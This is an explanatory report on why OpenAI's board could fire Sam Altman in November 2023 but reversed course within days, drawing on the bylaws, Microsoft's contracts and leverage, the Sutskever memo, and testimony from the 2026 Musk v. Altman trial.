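# Why OpenAI's Board Could Fire Sam Altman in November 2023 but Could Not Make It Last

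## What was OpenAI in November 2023, and what happened in the five days?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, its board of directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder. By the following Wednesday, Altman had the job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. This report examines why their decision lasted less than a week even though they had the legal power to make it.

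### A charity and its company

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a charity. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at all kinds of tasks, and to do it safely and for the good of humanity. Musk gave about $38 million in the early years and left the board in 2018.

Donations covered little of what OpenAI needed, because training AI systems takes enormous amounts of computing. In 2017, Musk and Altman asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers to train a system that could beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2, according to emails that later came out in court and were reported by the technology news site GeekWire. A Microsoft executive worked out the cost and called it a "non-starter", and OpenAI took the project to Google.

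In 2019 OpenAI's leaders set up a capped-profit company beneath the charity. Investors in the company could earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year in return for exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. It agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023, which made it by far the largest investor. The charity's directors, the nonprofit board, still controlled the company.

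By then the company had a business to run. Mira Murati, who became chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her a 2022 revenue target of $100 million was important for continued funding from Microsoft. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. Early in 2023 Altman texted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that OpenAI could serve only 6 million people a day and had turned away 50 million who tried to sign up. By the autumn OpenAI had about 770 employees and was on course for roughly $1 billion in revenue.

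Many of those employees were also about to have a chance to sell their holdings in OpenAI. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer, an arranged sale in which outside investors would buy employees' holdings at a set price, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The cash would go to the employees rather than the company. The deal had not closed when the board fired Altman.

The directors had formal authority, meaning the legal right to decide, over who ran OpenAI. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board, so it lacked that authority. Leverage is the ability to change someone else's decision by controlling something they need, with or without a legal right to decide. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and much of its money, and the staff supplied the work, so both had leverage over the directors even though neither had a vote.

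### Six directors, four votes

Three of the six directors in November 2023 worked at OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, the president and board chair; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, strategy director at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

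At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, but three resigned during the year: Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, both venture capitalists, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Nobody had replaced them by November.

Those vacancies mattered because of a rule in OpenAI's bylaws, in force since January 2016. A majority of the directors could remove any other director by signing a written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. A board of nine would have needed five signatures, but a board of six needed only four. Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley could therefore act without Altman or Brockman, provided that all four agreed. A single refusal would have left the board split three to three. If Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had stayed, the four would have needed the support of at least one of them, and no one knows how any of the three would have voted.

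Once Altman and Brockman were off the board, it had four members, and three made a majority. When Sutskever changed sides three days later, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley still had the votes to stand by the decision, so they gave way for some reason other than losing their majority.

### The timeline, 16 to 22 November 2023

Times are those of San Francisco.

- Thursday 16 November, night: the four directors told Murati that they were about to dismiss Altman. They wanted her as interim chief executive.
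- Friday 17 November, noon: the directors gave Altman the news on a video call and published a statement that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Murati had phoned Nadella only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard.
- Friday afternoon and evening: the directors had also removed Brockman from the board, though not from the company, and he quit within hours. Jakub Pachocki, a senior research leader, and a handful of other researchers resigned too.
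- Saturday 18 November: talks began about bringing Altman back. Press reports had the directors agreeing in principle to resign, but a deadline passed without a deal.
- Sunday 19 November: Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. The talks failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive in Murati's place.
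- Sunday night: Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.
- Monday 20 November: OpenAI's staff sent the board the employee letter, in which they threatened to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. In the end 745 people signed. Sutskever was one of them, and he publicly apologised for his part in the firing.
- Tuesday 21 November: Altman spent the day settling the membership of a new board, in talks that ran through Shear and the remaining directors and in texts with Microsoft's executives. Late that night OpenAI announced his return.
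- Wednesday 22 November: Altman was chief executive again, under a board of Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chair, the economist Lawrence Summers, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and Altman and Brockman did not regain theirs.

Some accounts date the settlement to Tuesday and others to Wednesday, probably because OpenAI announced it on Tuesday night in San Francisco, when it was already past midnight on the east coast.

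### Where the evidence comes from

In November 2023 reporters had to work hour by hour, and they relied heavily on anonymous sources close to the talks, many of whom had a stake in the outcome. For example, Saturday's reports that the directors had agreed to resign may have described a real offer that fell through, or one side may have been trying to make a resignation look inevitable. We can't tell which from the reports alone.

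Better evidence came from a lawsuit, Musk v. Altman. In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had turned a charity into a moneymaking business behind his back and enriched themselves by doing so. He also sued Microsoft for allegedly helping them. The case was not about whether the board should have fired Altman, but the firing came up because Musk's side accused Altman of deceiving people and, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), argued that the board had noticed the same conduct in 2023.

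That gave lawyers a reason to take depositions, which are sworn testimony given before trial, from the people involved. They deposed Sutskever in October 2025. No other witness had both voted to fire Altman and signed the letter demanding his return, so Sutskever's account carries unusual weight. But he was explaining his decision two years later, and he had publicly regretted it within three days of making it.

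In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the case and sent it to a jury, Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. A large batch of exhibits became public the same month. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents, including emails, slide decks, text messages and the deposition testimony of Murati, Nadella, Toner and McCauley.

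The text messages are the best of this material. Altman and Nadella wrote them to each other during the crisis, with no court in mind, and each is timestamped to the minute. They are good evidence of what Altman and Microsoft's leaders told each other, but much weaker evidence of what the directors were thinking. The public version of one thread also hides the names of people whom Altman and Microsoft discussed for the new board but did not choose.

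A larger problem is that the litigants chose the exhibits. GeekWire cautions that the January batch is a partial record, picked to support Musk's claims. Musk's lawyers had good reason to file whatever made Altman look untrustworthy and Microsoft look powerful. Even a genuine message can mislead if the one that explains it was not filed.

The trial partly corrected this, because each side could cross-examine the other's witnesses. It opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* reports 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses. Altman, Brockman, Musk and Nadella all testified, and jurors also heard from Toner and McCauley about the decision to fire Altman.

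Musk originally made dozens of claims, but the jurors heard three: that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust, that they had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had aided the breach. Musk had dropped the fraud claims on the eve of trial, according to *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026).

On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued after a three-year limit had expired. They answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form (The Decoder, 2026), so they decided none of the claims on the merits. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

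The dismissal leaves a detailed record of November 2023, much of it sworn, but no judge or jury has decided whom to believe where witnesses disagree. The sequence of events is well established because messages and public announcements document most of it. Accounts of motives and private conversations still depend on the word of people whose reputations, and in some cases fortunes, are at stake. Brockman, for example, testified that his holding in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

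An appeal could in principle reopen the case. On the day of the verdict, Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, planned to ask the judge for permission to appeal immediately, without waiting for the claims she had held back from this trial.

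Gonzalez Rogers thought an appeal would be hard to win because when Musk's time to sue ran out is a question of fact, Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Appeals courts seldom overturn a finding of fact supported by substantial evidence.

The result has not changed so far. In July 2026 Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, reported that Musk had won an order that could bring his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft before the court. There has been no sign since then of an appeals court ruling on the charity claims. Even a win for Musk on appeal would first reopen the question of whether he sued in time. The underlying dispute is about what OpenAI's founders owed to a charity and its donors, and nobody in the case has asked a court to decide whether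 the board was right to fire Altman.

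## What could the board lawfully do, and what did it not control?

The nonprofit board controlled a charity, OpenAI, Inc., and the charity controlled everything else through a chain of Delaware companies. OpenAI (2025) listed the main ones in a court filing against Musk, and TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025) has a chart of how they fitted together. From the top down:

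- OpenAI, Inc. was the charity, which the founders incorporated on 8 December 2015.
- OpenAI GP LLC belonged wholly to the charity. It was the manager of the companies below it, which means it had the legal right to run them.
- A holding company pooled the stakes of the charity, the employees and investors other than Microsoft.
- OpenAI Global, LLC was the capped-profit company. OpenAI formed it in December 2022, just before Microsoft's $10 billion investment. The holding company owned most of it, and Microsoft had a minority stake.
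- OpenAI OpCo, LLC employed the staff. It was the original capped-profit company of 2019 under a new name and legal form.

Employees and investors could not outvote OpenAI GP LLC, which the charity wholly owned, however large their stakes were. Fortune (2023) reviewed a structure chart from late 2022 that showed the charity had full governance rights over the holding company. This arrangement lasted until October 2025, when the for-profit became a public benefit corporation, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests.

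The directors could formally give orders all the way down this chain, but in practice the orders went through Altman, who was also chief executive of OpenAI GP LLC. He signed Aestas (2023), the agreement for a company that held employees' stakes, for the manager and, under a power of attorney, for the members.

### The cap and the duty to the mission

The cap on investors' returns did not affect who made decisions. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could eventually return $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the charity.

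The cap was so high that Microsoft still had strong commercial reasons to care who ran OpenAI. In a July 2019 email, one of the exhibits that GeekWire reviewed, Microsoft's chief financial officer Amy Hood told colleagues that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she doubted it was "terribly constraining". She expected Microsoft to make far more from selling cloud computing than from its capped return. By January 2023 Microsoft's executives were telling Microsoft's board about a return of $92 billion, according to California Insider.

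The directors owed their duty to the charity's purpose. Under its certificate of incorporation, the charity is "not organized for the private gain of any person", and its property is permanently dedicated to charitable purposes. OpenAI filed the certificate and its bylaws with California's attorney general as part of its *Initial Registration Form* (2017).

When OpenAI set up the capped-profit company in 2019, it gave the company the same priority. OpenAI announced that the company's main legal duty was to advance the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely and for everyone's benefit. Investors and employees had to sign agreements accepting this. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, pointed out to state attorneys general that the duty was contractual, because OpenAI had written it into the company's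 operating agreement.

A notice at the front of OpenAI's agreement for employees' stakes warned that the mission takes "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" and that the company might never make one. The operating agreement for outside investors advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", a warning that *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* also discusses.

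In an ordinary company, shareholders could vote out directors who put an $86 billion valuation at risk. OpenAI's investors had no vote on who sat on its board, as Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. The directors also owed investors no duty to produce a return. The outside check on the board came from the attorneys general, who supervise charities.

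This gave the directors wide legal discretion but little guidance, because the mission doesn't specify when the board must fire a chief executive. Two directors could disagree in good faith about whether firing Altman would make AI safer. A director who voted to fire him could also decide later, under the same duty, that a company without staff couldn't serve the mission.

### How four directors could remove a chief executive

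The bylaw that let a majority of the directors act by written consent covers only removing directors, and a different bylaw covers firing the chief executive.

Under the bylaws, the directors serve both as the board, which runs the charity, and as the charity's "members", who alone can elect or remove a director. The members can remove a director at any time, with or without cause, and in November 2023 four signatures were enough to do so.

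The board can also dismiss the chief executive at any time, with or without cause. It can do so without a meeting only if every director consents in writing. Otherwise it must hold a meeting and notify each director by phone or electronic message at least 48 hours beforehand.

So the four directors could not simply sign a paper firing Altman while he and Brockman were still on the board. Neither man was likely to consent, and calling a meeting would have given them two days to organise. There was a lawful way around this, in two steps:

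1. The four sign as members to remove Altman and Brockman from the board.
2. The four are now the entire board, so they can dismiss the chief executive by unanimous written consent.

This may be one reason Brockman had to leave the board even though the directors wanted to keep him at the company. It also means the second step needed all four directors. If Sutskever had backed out between the two steps, the other three would have had to call a meeting, where they could have outvoted him.

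It is unclear whether the directors took the steps in this order. Confino wrote that Brockman lost his seat shortly after Altman's firing, but that may only reflect when each of them heard the news. If the directors fired Altman at a meeting Brockman didn't know about, Brockman could have argued that the vote was invalid. He would have gained little, because the same four people could have redone the vote properly within minutes.

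Under the certificate of December 2015, the charity has no members, but the bylaws adopted a month later make the directors its members. The discrepancy probably made no practical difference, since only the directors had a vote in either case.

The more important oddity is that the 2016 bylaws allow at most seven directors, yet nine people sat on the board in early 2023. The members had presumably amended the bylaws by then, and if they changed that clause, they could have changed others. Reporters in 2023 still treated the 2016 removal rule as current, and neither Altman nor Brockman went to court over it. The board therefore very likely had the power it used, but the 2016 text alone doesn't prove it.

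### What Microsoft's contracts gave it

Under its 2019 partnership agreement, OpenAI needed its investors' approval for "Major Decisions". According to an internal OpenAI memo that GeekWire reviewed, these included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Investors voted in proportion to the money they had contributed, and a majority decided. Microsoft had contributed 85%, though Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, put its share above 90%. With either share, Microsoft could block any Major Decision.

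Microsoft could use a veto to stop OpenAI from doing certain things, but could not make it do anything. The choice of chief executive is not among the decisions in the memo. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who worked on the investments, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights".

Microsoft's behaviour in November 2023 also suggests that it had no contractual right to be consulted. The directors fired Altman without consulting it, and Nadella responded by calling for changes to OpenAI's governance. If Microsoft had already had such a right, he would surely have invoked it.

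The terms had also changed by 2023. The best public account of them is *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA opened its inquiry because it suspected, from Microsoft's part in Altman's return, that Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI.

The CMA found that Microsoft and OpenAI had replaced the 2019 agreements in March 2021 and again in January 2023. The 2023 version limited investors' votes to the usual investor protections and left strategy and management to OpenAI GP LLC. Microsoft evidently kept some veto over restructuring, because Wetter testified that OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to create the public benefit corporation in 2025. But the 85% figure comes from the 2019 agreement, and the CMA redacted the details of the 2023 voting rights, so it is unclear whether that figure still applied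 when the board fired Altman.

The 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed Microsoft to appoint a director to the nonprofit board. It never did, and the 2023 agreements no longer included that right.

A Microsoft director could have made it harder to fire Altman in November 2023. The board would have had seven directors, and four signatures would still have been enough to remove Altman and Brockman from it, leaving the Microsoft director and four others. Under the 2016 rules, those four would have needed the Microsoft director's signature to fire Altman without a meeting. Otherwise, they would have had to give 48 hours' notice of a meeting. They could have removed the Microsoft director too, but that would have started a fight with their largest investor before they had dismissed Altman.

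Microsoft's other contractual rights did not involve voting, and changing the chief executive did not affect them. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could still use and sell the technology itself. According to Piedmont Exedra, Nadella testified that the deals also entitled Microsoft to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI.

Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, and the nonprofit board had the right to decide when OpenAI had reached it. In theory this gave the board strong leverage, but it would have been very hard to use in November 2023, because the directors would have had to argue that OpenAI had already built AGI.

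Microsoft was also OpenAI's only cloud supplier, under a contract that ran to 2030, and OpenAI had to run all its models and products on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft had promised to build supercomputers for OpenAI, so cutting it off would have risked a breach of contract and damaged Microsoft's own products. Confino's description of the ability to withhold computing as Microsoft's "even bigger trump card" is therefore probably too simple. But OpenAI's need for computing was growing fast, and a supplier can do a lot of harm just by being slow or unhelpful about extra capacity. The CMA concluded that control of computing allowed Microsoft to put significant pressure on OpenAI.

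The CMA concluded overall that Microsoft had a high degree of "material influence" over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. In the terms used here, Microsoft had leverage without formal authority. The CMA assessed the relationship as of March 2025, after OpenAI had won the right to get some of its computing elsewhere. OpenAI had no such alternative in November 2023, so Microsoft's leverage was, if anything, greater then.

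### What a vote could not command

The directors' formal authority covered almost every big decision at OpenAI. To carry those decisions out, they needed other people.

| What the board could decide | What it needed from others |
|---|---|
| Who was chief executive | A successor, and executives willing to work for that person |
| What OpenAI researched and released | Staff who chose to stay |
| Whether ChatGPT kept running and new models got trained | Microsoft's computers |
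| Whether to raise more money | Investors who still wanted to put money in |
| Who else could use OpenAI's technology | Microsoft's agreement, because it already had an exclusive licence |

The staff were the hardest to replace, and they could leave most easily because employees can quit and California law makes most non-compete agreements unenforceable. OpenAI's one financial hold over them was their profit participation units, which were claims on its future profits in place of ordinary shares. Anyone who left would lose the units that had not yet vested. Under the 2023 agreement, a new grant normally vested over four years, with a quarter vesting at the end of the first year and the rest in monthly instalments. Quitting could therefore be expensive, but another employer could offer to cover the loss.

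The board even had legal power over the tender offer. The manager, OpenAI GP LLC, decided how many units employees could sell, when, at what price and to whom. It could approve a sale or call one off, but could not make an investor buy.

If investors had pulled back, the directors could not have paid for OpenAI's computing with the charity's own money. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 describes the charity as "the governing body for all of OpenAI" but reports total assets of about $23 million, less than 0.2% of the $13 billion that Microsoft had committed.

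### Why the person with the information often decides

Even before anyone threatened to leave, Altman had more say over OpenAI than the bylaws suggest. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explain how this happens by distinguishing formal authority from real authority, which is actual control over a decision and often belongs to whoever has the information.

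In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose a project. Some projects would be disastrous for both, so neither wants to pick blindly. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e.

If the superior finds out, the superior picks the project they like best. If only the subordinate finds out, the subordinate recommends their own favourite, and the superior approves it if they expect it to be better than doing nothing. If neither finds out, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore gets their way with probability (1 − E) × e, even though they have no right to decide.

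Suppose a board knows enough to judge 10% of proposals for itself, while the chief executive understands 90%. The chief executive then effectively decides 81% of proposals, which is 90% of the 90% that the board cannot judge. The board decides 10%, and the remaining 9%, which neither can judge, do not go ahead. These numbers are made up, but they show how a board can hold every legal right and still decide very little.

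The board could investigate more, but that takes time and discourages the chief executive, who has less reason to look for good ideas if the board is likely to overrule them. Aghion and Tirole found that subordinates gain real authority when their superiors are overloaded or have to decide quickly.

OpenAI's outside directors had to rely on Altman, or on people who reported to him, for much of what they knew about its products and contracts. Altman worked at OpenAI full time, while D'Angelo and Toner both had jobs elsewhere. The charity reported two employees for 2023 and no spending on salaries, so the directors had hardly anyone of their own to look into things.

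When Altman brought the board a proposal, the directors could approve or block it, but they rarely knew enough to come up with a better one. Approving it was usually sensible. Some decisions never reached them. They learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and Toner testified that she was "used to the board not being very informed".

Deferring to the chief executive makes sense only while the board trusts what the chief executive tells it. If directors can't judge proposals themselves and come to doubt the chief executive's word, they can't safely rely on the chief executive's judgment either. Replacing the chief executive is then an obvious move, because they can do it without understanding each project. The board's complaint that Altman had not been "consistently candid" fits this reasoning, whether or not it was fair to him.

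The directors also had better information than usual about Altman. Sutskever, who worked inside the company, had given the outside directors a report on Altman's conduct, so this time they did not have to rely on Altman's own account. They used their authority under the bylaws to fire him.

The directors then had to judge whether the staff would stay, whether the executives would accept a new chief executive, and what Microsoft would do. All three knew far more about their own intentions than the board did, and Altman was in touch with all of them.

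Aghion and Tirole's model does not cover what happened after the board fired Altman. In the model, a project goes ahead once the superior has chosen it, and the subordinate cannot leave and take the workforce along. OpenAI's directors had no guarantee that their decision would last or that employees would stay if Altman left.

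## Why did the board fire Altman, and did its handling cost it the decision?

The four directors fired Altman because they no longer believed what he told them. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

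A person familiar with the directors' thinking denied the widespread guess that an alarming technical breakthrough had prompted the firing, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023). Toner also denied it in 2024.

### The Sutskever memo

The most detailed version of the case against Altman is a 52-page memo that Sutskever sent to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever* of October 2025, he said the memo came about after he told the three about his concerns and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. On the first page he wrote that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against each other. Sutskever testified that he had thought "termination" was the appropriate action.

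The New Yorker put the material at about 70 pages. The higher figure may include a separate memo Sutskever wrote criticising Brockman, but that memo isn't public, so nobody outside the case can check.

The memo was mostly about how Altman managed people. Its main complaints included:

- **A safety review.** Altman allegedly misreported a lawyer's opinion about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed one.
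- **Conflicting promises.** Altman told Sutskever and Pachocki different things about how the company would be run.
- **Avoiding a decision.** Dario Amodei, a research leader who later co-founded the rival company Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting this.
- **Retaliation.** Altman allegedly punished Murati in subtle ways after she gave him critical feedback.
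- **His previous job.** Altman had allegedly been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, for similar behaviour.

Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from Murati, and he testified that he "fully believed" what she told him. He also heard the Y Combinator story from Murati, who said she had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it.

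The memo and Murati's own testimony are therefore not two independent sources. Where they agree, that is often because Sutskever was repeating Murati.

Murati did stand by her criticisms under oath. She testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" and was sometimes deceptive with her, The Standard reported. She had also complained to him directly. In *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, Field describes a September 2022 document in which Murati wrote that constant panic and changing priorities were creating chaos.

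But she testified that her concerns were "completely management related" and that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive. She was Sutskever's main source but did not share his conclusion, and the directors were about to ask her to take Altman's job.

### The GPT-4 Turbo review

The GPT-4 Turbo complaint was the most serious in the memo because it connected Altman's honesty to safety. OpenAI had an internal safety board that reviewed new models before release. According to Murati, Altman told her that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need this review.

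Murati then checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department. She testified that what Kwon said and what Altman said "were not the same thing", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. When a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said "no", as Futurism's *Under Oath* also reported.

This is good evidence that Altman gave Murati a wrong account of Kwon's view. It is weaker evidence that he lied, since he could have misunderstood Kwon, and Murati called the discrepancy a "misalignment". It doesn't show that the model was unsafe or that skipping a review was a bad decision.

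Sutskever knew even less. He said in his deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had never spoken to Kwon. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that a nonprofit board could not accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and lying about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. That seems right, but Piedmont Exedra notes that Musk's lawyer had asked Schizer to assume those facts.

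### What the directors saw for themselves

The outside directors also had complaints that did not depend on Murati. The best known is that they weren't told about ChatGPT before its release. Toner has given two slightly different accounts of how they found out. In a 2024 interview, she said "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). In her testimony, she said she first heard when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew (Slashdot, *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*). Both accounts can be true if the employee asked because people were already talking about it on Twitter.

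Zilis, who was on the board then and later had reasons to side with Musk, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Three of the directors worked at OpenAI and presumably knew about the release, so the complaint is really that Altman did not tell the outside directors.

Other examples come from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about OpenAI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises her account in *OpenAI #12*:

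- Altman told the board that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner found that it had approved only one.
- Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors.
- Altman personally owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund and had not told the directors. He said the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons.
- Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board. McCauley had said no such thing.

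The jury never saw Hagey's article. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers ruled that it was hearsay because no witness at the trial had written it. The article still seems broadly reliable, though not exact. When lawyers read two of its sentences to Sutskever in his deposition, he confirmed the one about waiting for the right moment to replace Altman, but corrected the one about him expecting employees to cheer.

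The story about McCauley is the most damaging of the four, and it has some support elsewhere. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, which angered Altman. Toner said that he then lied to other directors to push her out. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) reported, citing anonymous sources, that Altman offered during the talks about his return to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views.

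Altman may have had a fair reason for wanting Toner off the board. Sutskever thought her paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and at one point he told Altman he supported removing her. The directors objected to how Altman allegedly tried to remove her.

This mattered so much because removing Toner from the six-member board took four signatures. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever made three, and McCauley would have been the fourth. If Altman did invent McCauley's opinion, he was misleading one director about another to change who controlled the board.

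### Altman's answer

Altman denied all this in general terms at the trial. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, and he blamed the dispute partly on "misunderstandings" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He also said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations. When Musk's lawyer asked him whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied "I believe so", Bloomberg Government reported.

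"Misunderstandings" could plausibly explain any one of these incidents, but it is a less plausible explanation for all of them, particularly since they involved different people over about a year. A busy chief executive could misremember which enhancements had been approved, or misreport what a lawyer had said. But the directors had to judge a pattern, which is hard to prove to someone who hasn't watched it develop. Toner said Altman could always come up with an innocuous explanation, which is why the board took so long to act.

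Every witness had something at stake. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, and Murati now runs a competing AI company. Sutskever valued his OpenAI stake at about $7 billion and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. He therefore had good reason to play down his complaints about Altman, which makes his confirmation that he had meant them somewhat more credible.

The directors probably had good grounds for distrusting Altman. Whether those grounds justified firing him depends on how much dishonesty a board should tolerate from a successful chief executive, and on how well the directors had checked the facts.

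### Why the directors acted in secret

Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, though he would not call it planning because it "didn't seem feasible". He told the lawyers that he was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened when several directors left in quick succession. He also collected evidence during that time, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time".

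Even then the plan needed all four votes, and the four did not entirely trust each other. Al-Sibai writes in *Trial by Fire* that when Sutskever first approached the outside directors, they worried he might be a spy testing their loyalty to Altman.

Sutskever withheld the memo from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". He sent it to the outside directors using a form of disappearing email because he worried it might leak. Toner also feared that Altman would interfere. If he had any inkling of the plan, "he would pull out all the stops" to prevent it, she said in an interview quoted in *Helen Toner explains why Sam Altman was fired*.

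They were probably right to worry. Sutskever changed sides within three days of the firing, under pressure from colleagues and when the company appeared to be collapsing. If Altman had been able to apply that pressure a week earlier, the board might never have had a fourth vote to fire him.

So the directors had to keep the plan from Altman, and from anyone likely to tell him, until they had voted. This limited how well they could prepare, because they could not sound out the staff, approach investors or openly interview candidates for Altman's job.

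### What they didn't check

Secrecy does not explain everything the directors left undone. In the memo, Sutskever suggested people for them to talk to, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, who both worked at OpenAI. He testified that he never discussed these suggestions with the other directors and did not know whether anyone had followed them up. As far as he knew, nobody on the board had spoken to Peter Welinder, whom he had named as a witness. He had not spoken to Kwon or to Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Altman and Murati, and when asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

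He gave no sign that the directors had weighed the risk of a leak and decided against interviews. Any of these people might have told Altman, so talking to only one or two would have been much less risky than talking to them all. Kwon was the obvious choice because he could have cleared up what he had told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo. Even one confirmed example would have given the directors solid evidence to cite later.

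The directors did not ask Altman for his side either. He testified that he was completely shocked when they told him he was fired, and that he warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos. According to Lopatto's account of the trial, he recalled saying, "This is a terrible way to execute it." The directors said it was too late to stop.

A hearing beforehand would have revealed the plan. But the four directors could have removed Altman and Brockman from the board first, to secure their majority, and then questioned both men before deciding who should run the company. The news would have leaked within hours, so this would have gained them only a little time. Still, they could have told the staff that they had heard Altman out, and they might have learned which of their complaints he could answer.

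According to Field, the four signed a document on 16 November that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. They told Murati that night and Altman at noon the next day, and announced the decision soon afterwards. Sutskever later said the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". He was answering a lawyer for OpenAI, who wanted the board to look careless, but he was also criticising his own work.

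The process can be called rushed even though Sutskever had been thinking about it for a year and Bloomberg's sources described months of discussion among the directors. They probably spent nearly all of that time on whether to fire Altman and very little on what would happen the next day. Sutskever said he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". If the other three directors thought so too, they would have seen little need for a plan to win the staff over.

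### Murati and the missing explanation

The directors were essentially relying on Murati to manage the staff's reaction. In their statement (OpenAI, 2023), they called her "exceptionally qualified" and said they expected a "seamless transition". Hagey, quoted in Reece (2025), writes that they had "banked on Murati calming employees" while they looked for a permanent chief executive. Instead, Murati was soon working to bring Altman back.

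The directors had wrongly counted on Murati as an ally. She had given Sutskever evidence and talked with him about removing Altman, but she doesn't seem to have promised to defend the decision in public. According to Toner, Murati did not want to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" what it had done. Toner thought Murati had this backwards, because her own support would have made the firing legitimate.

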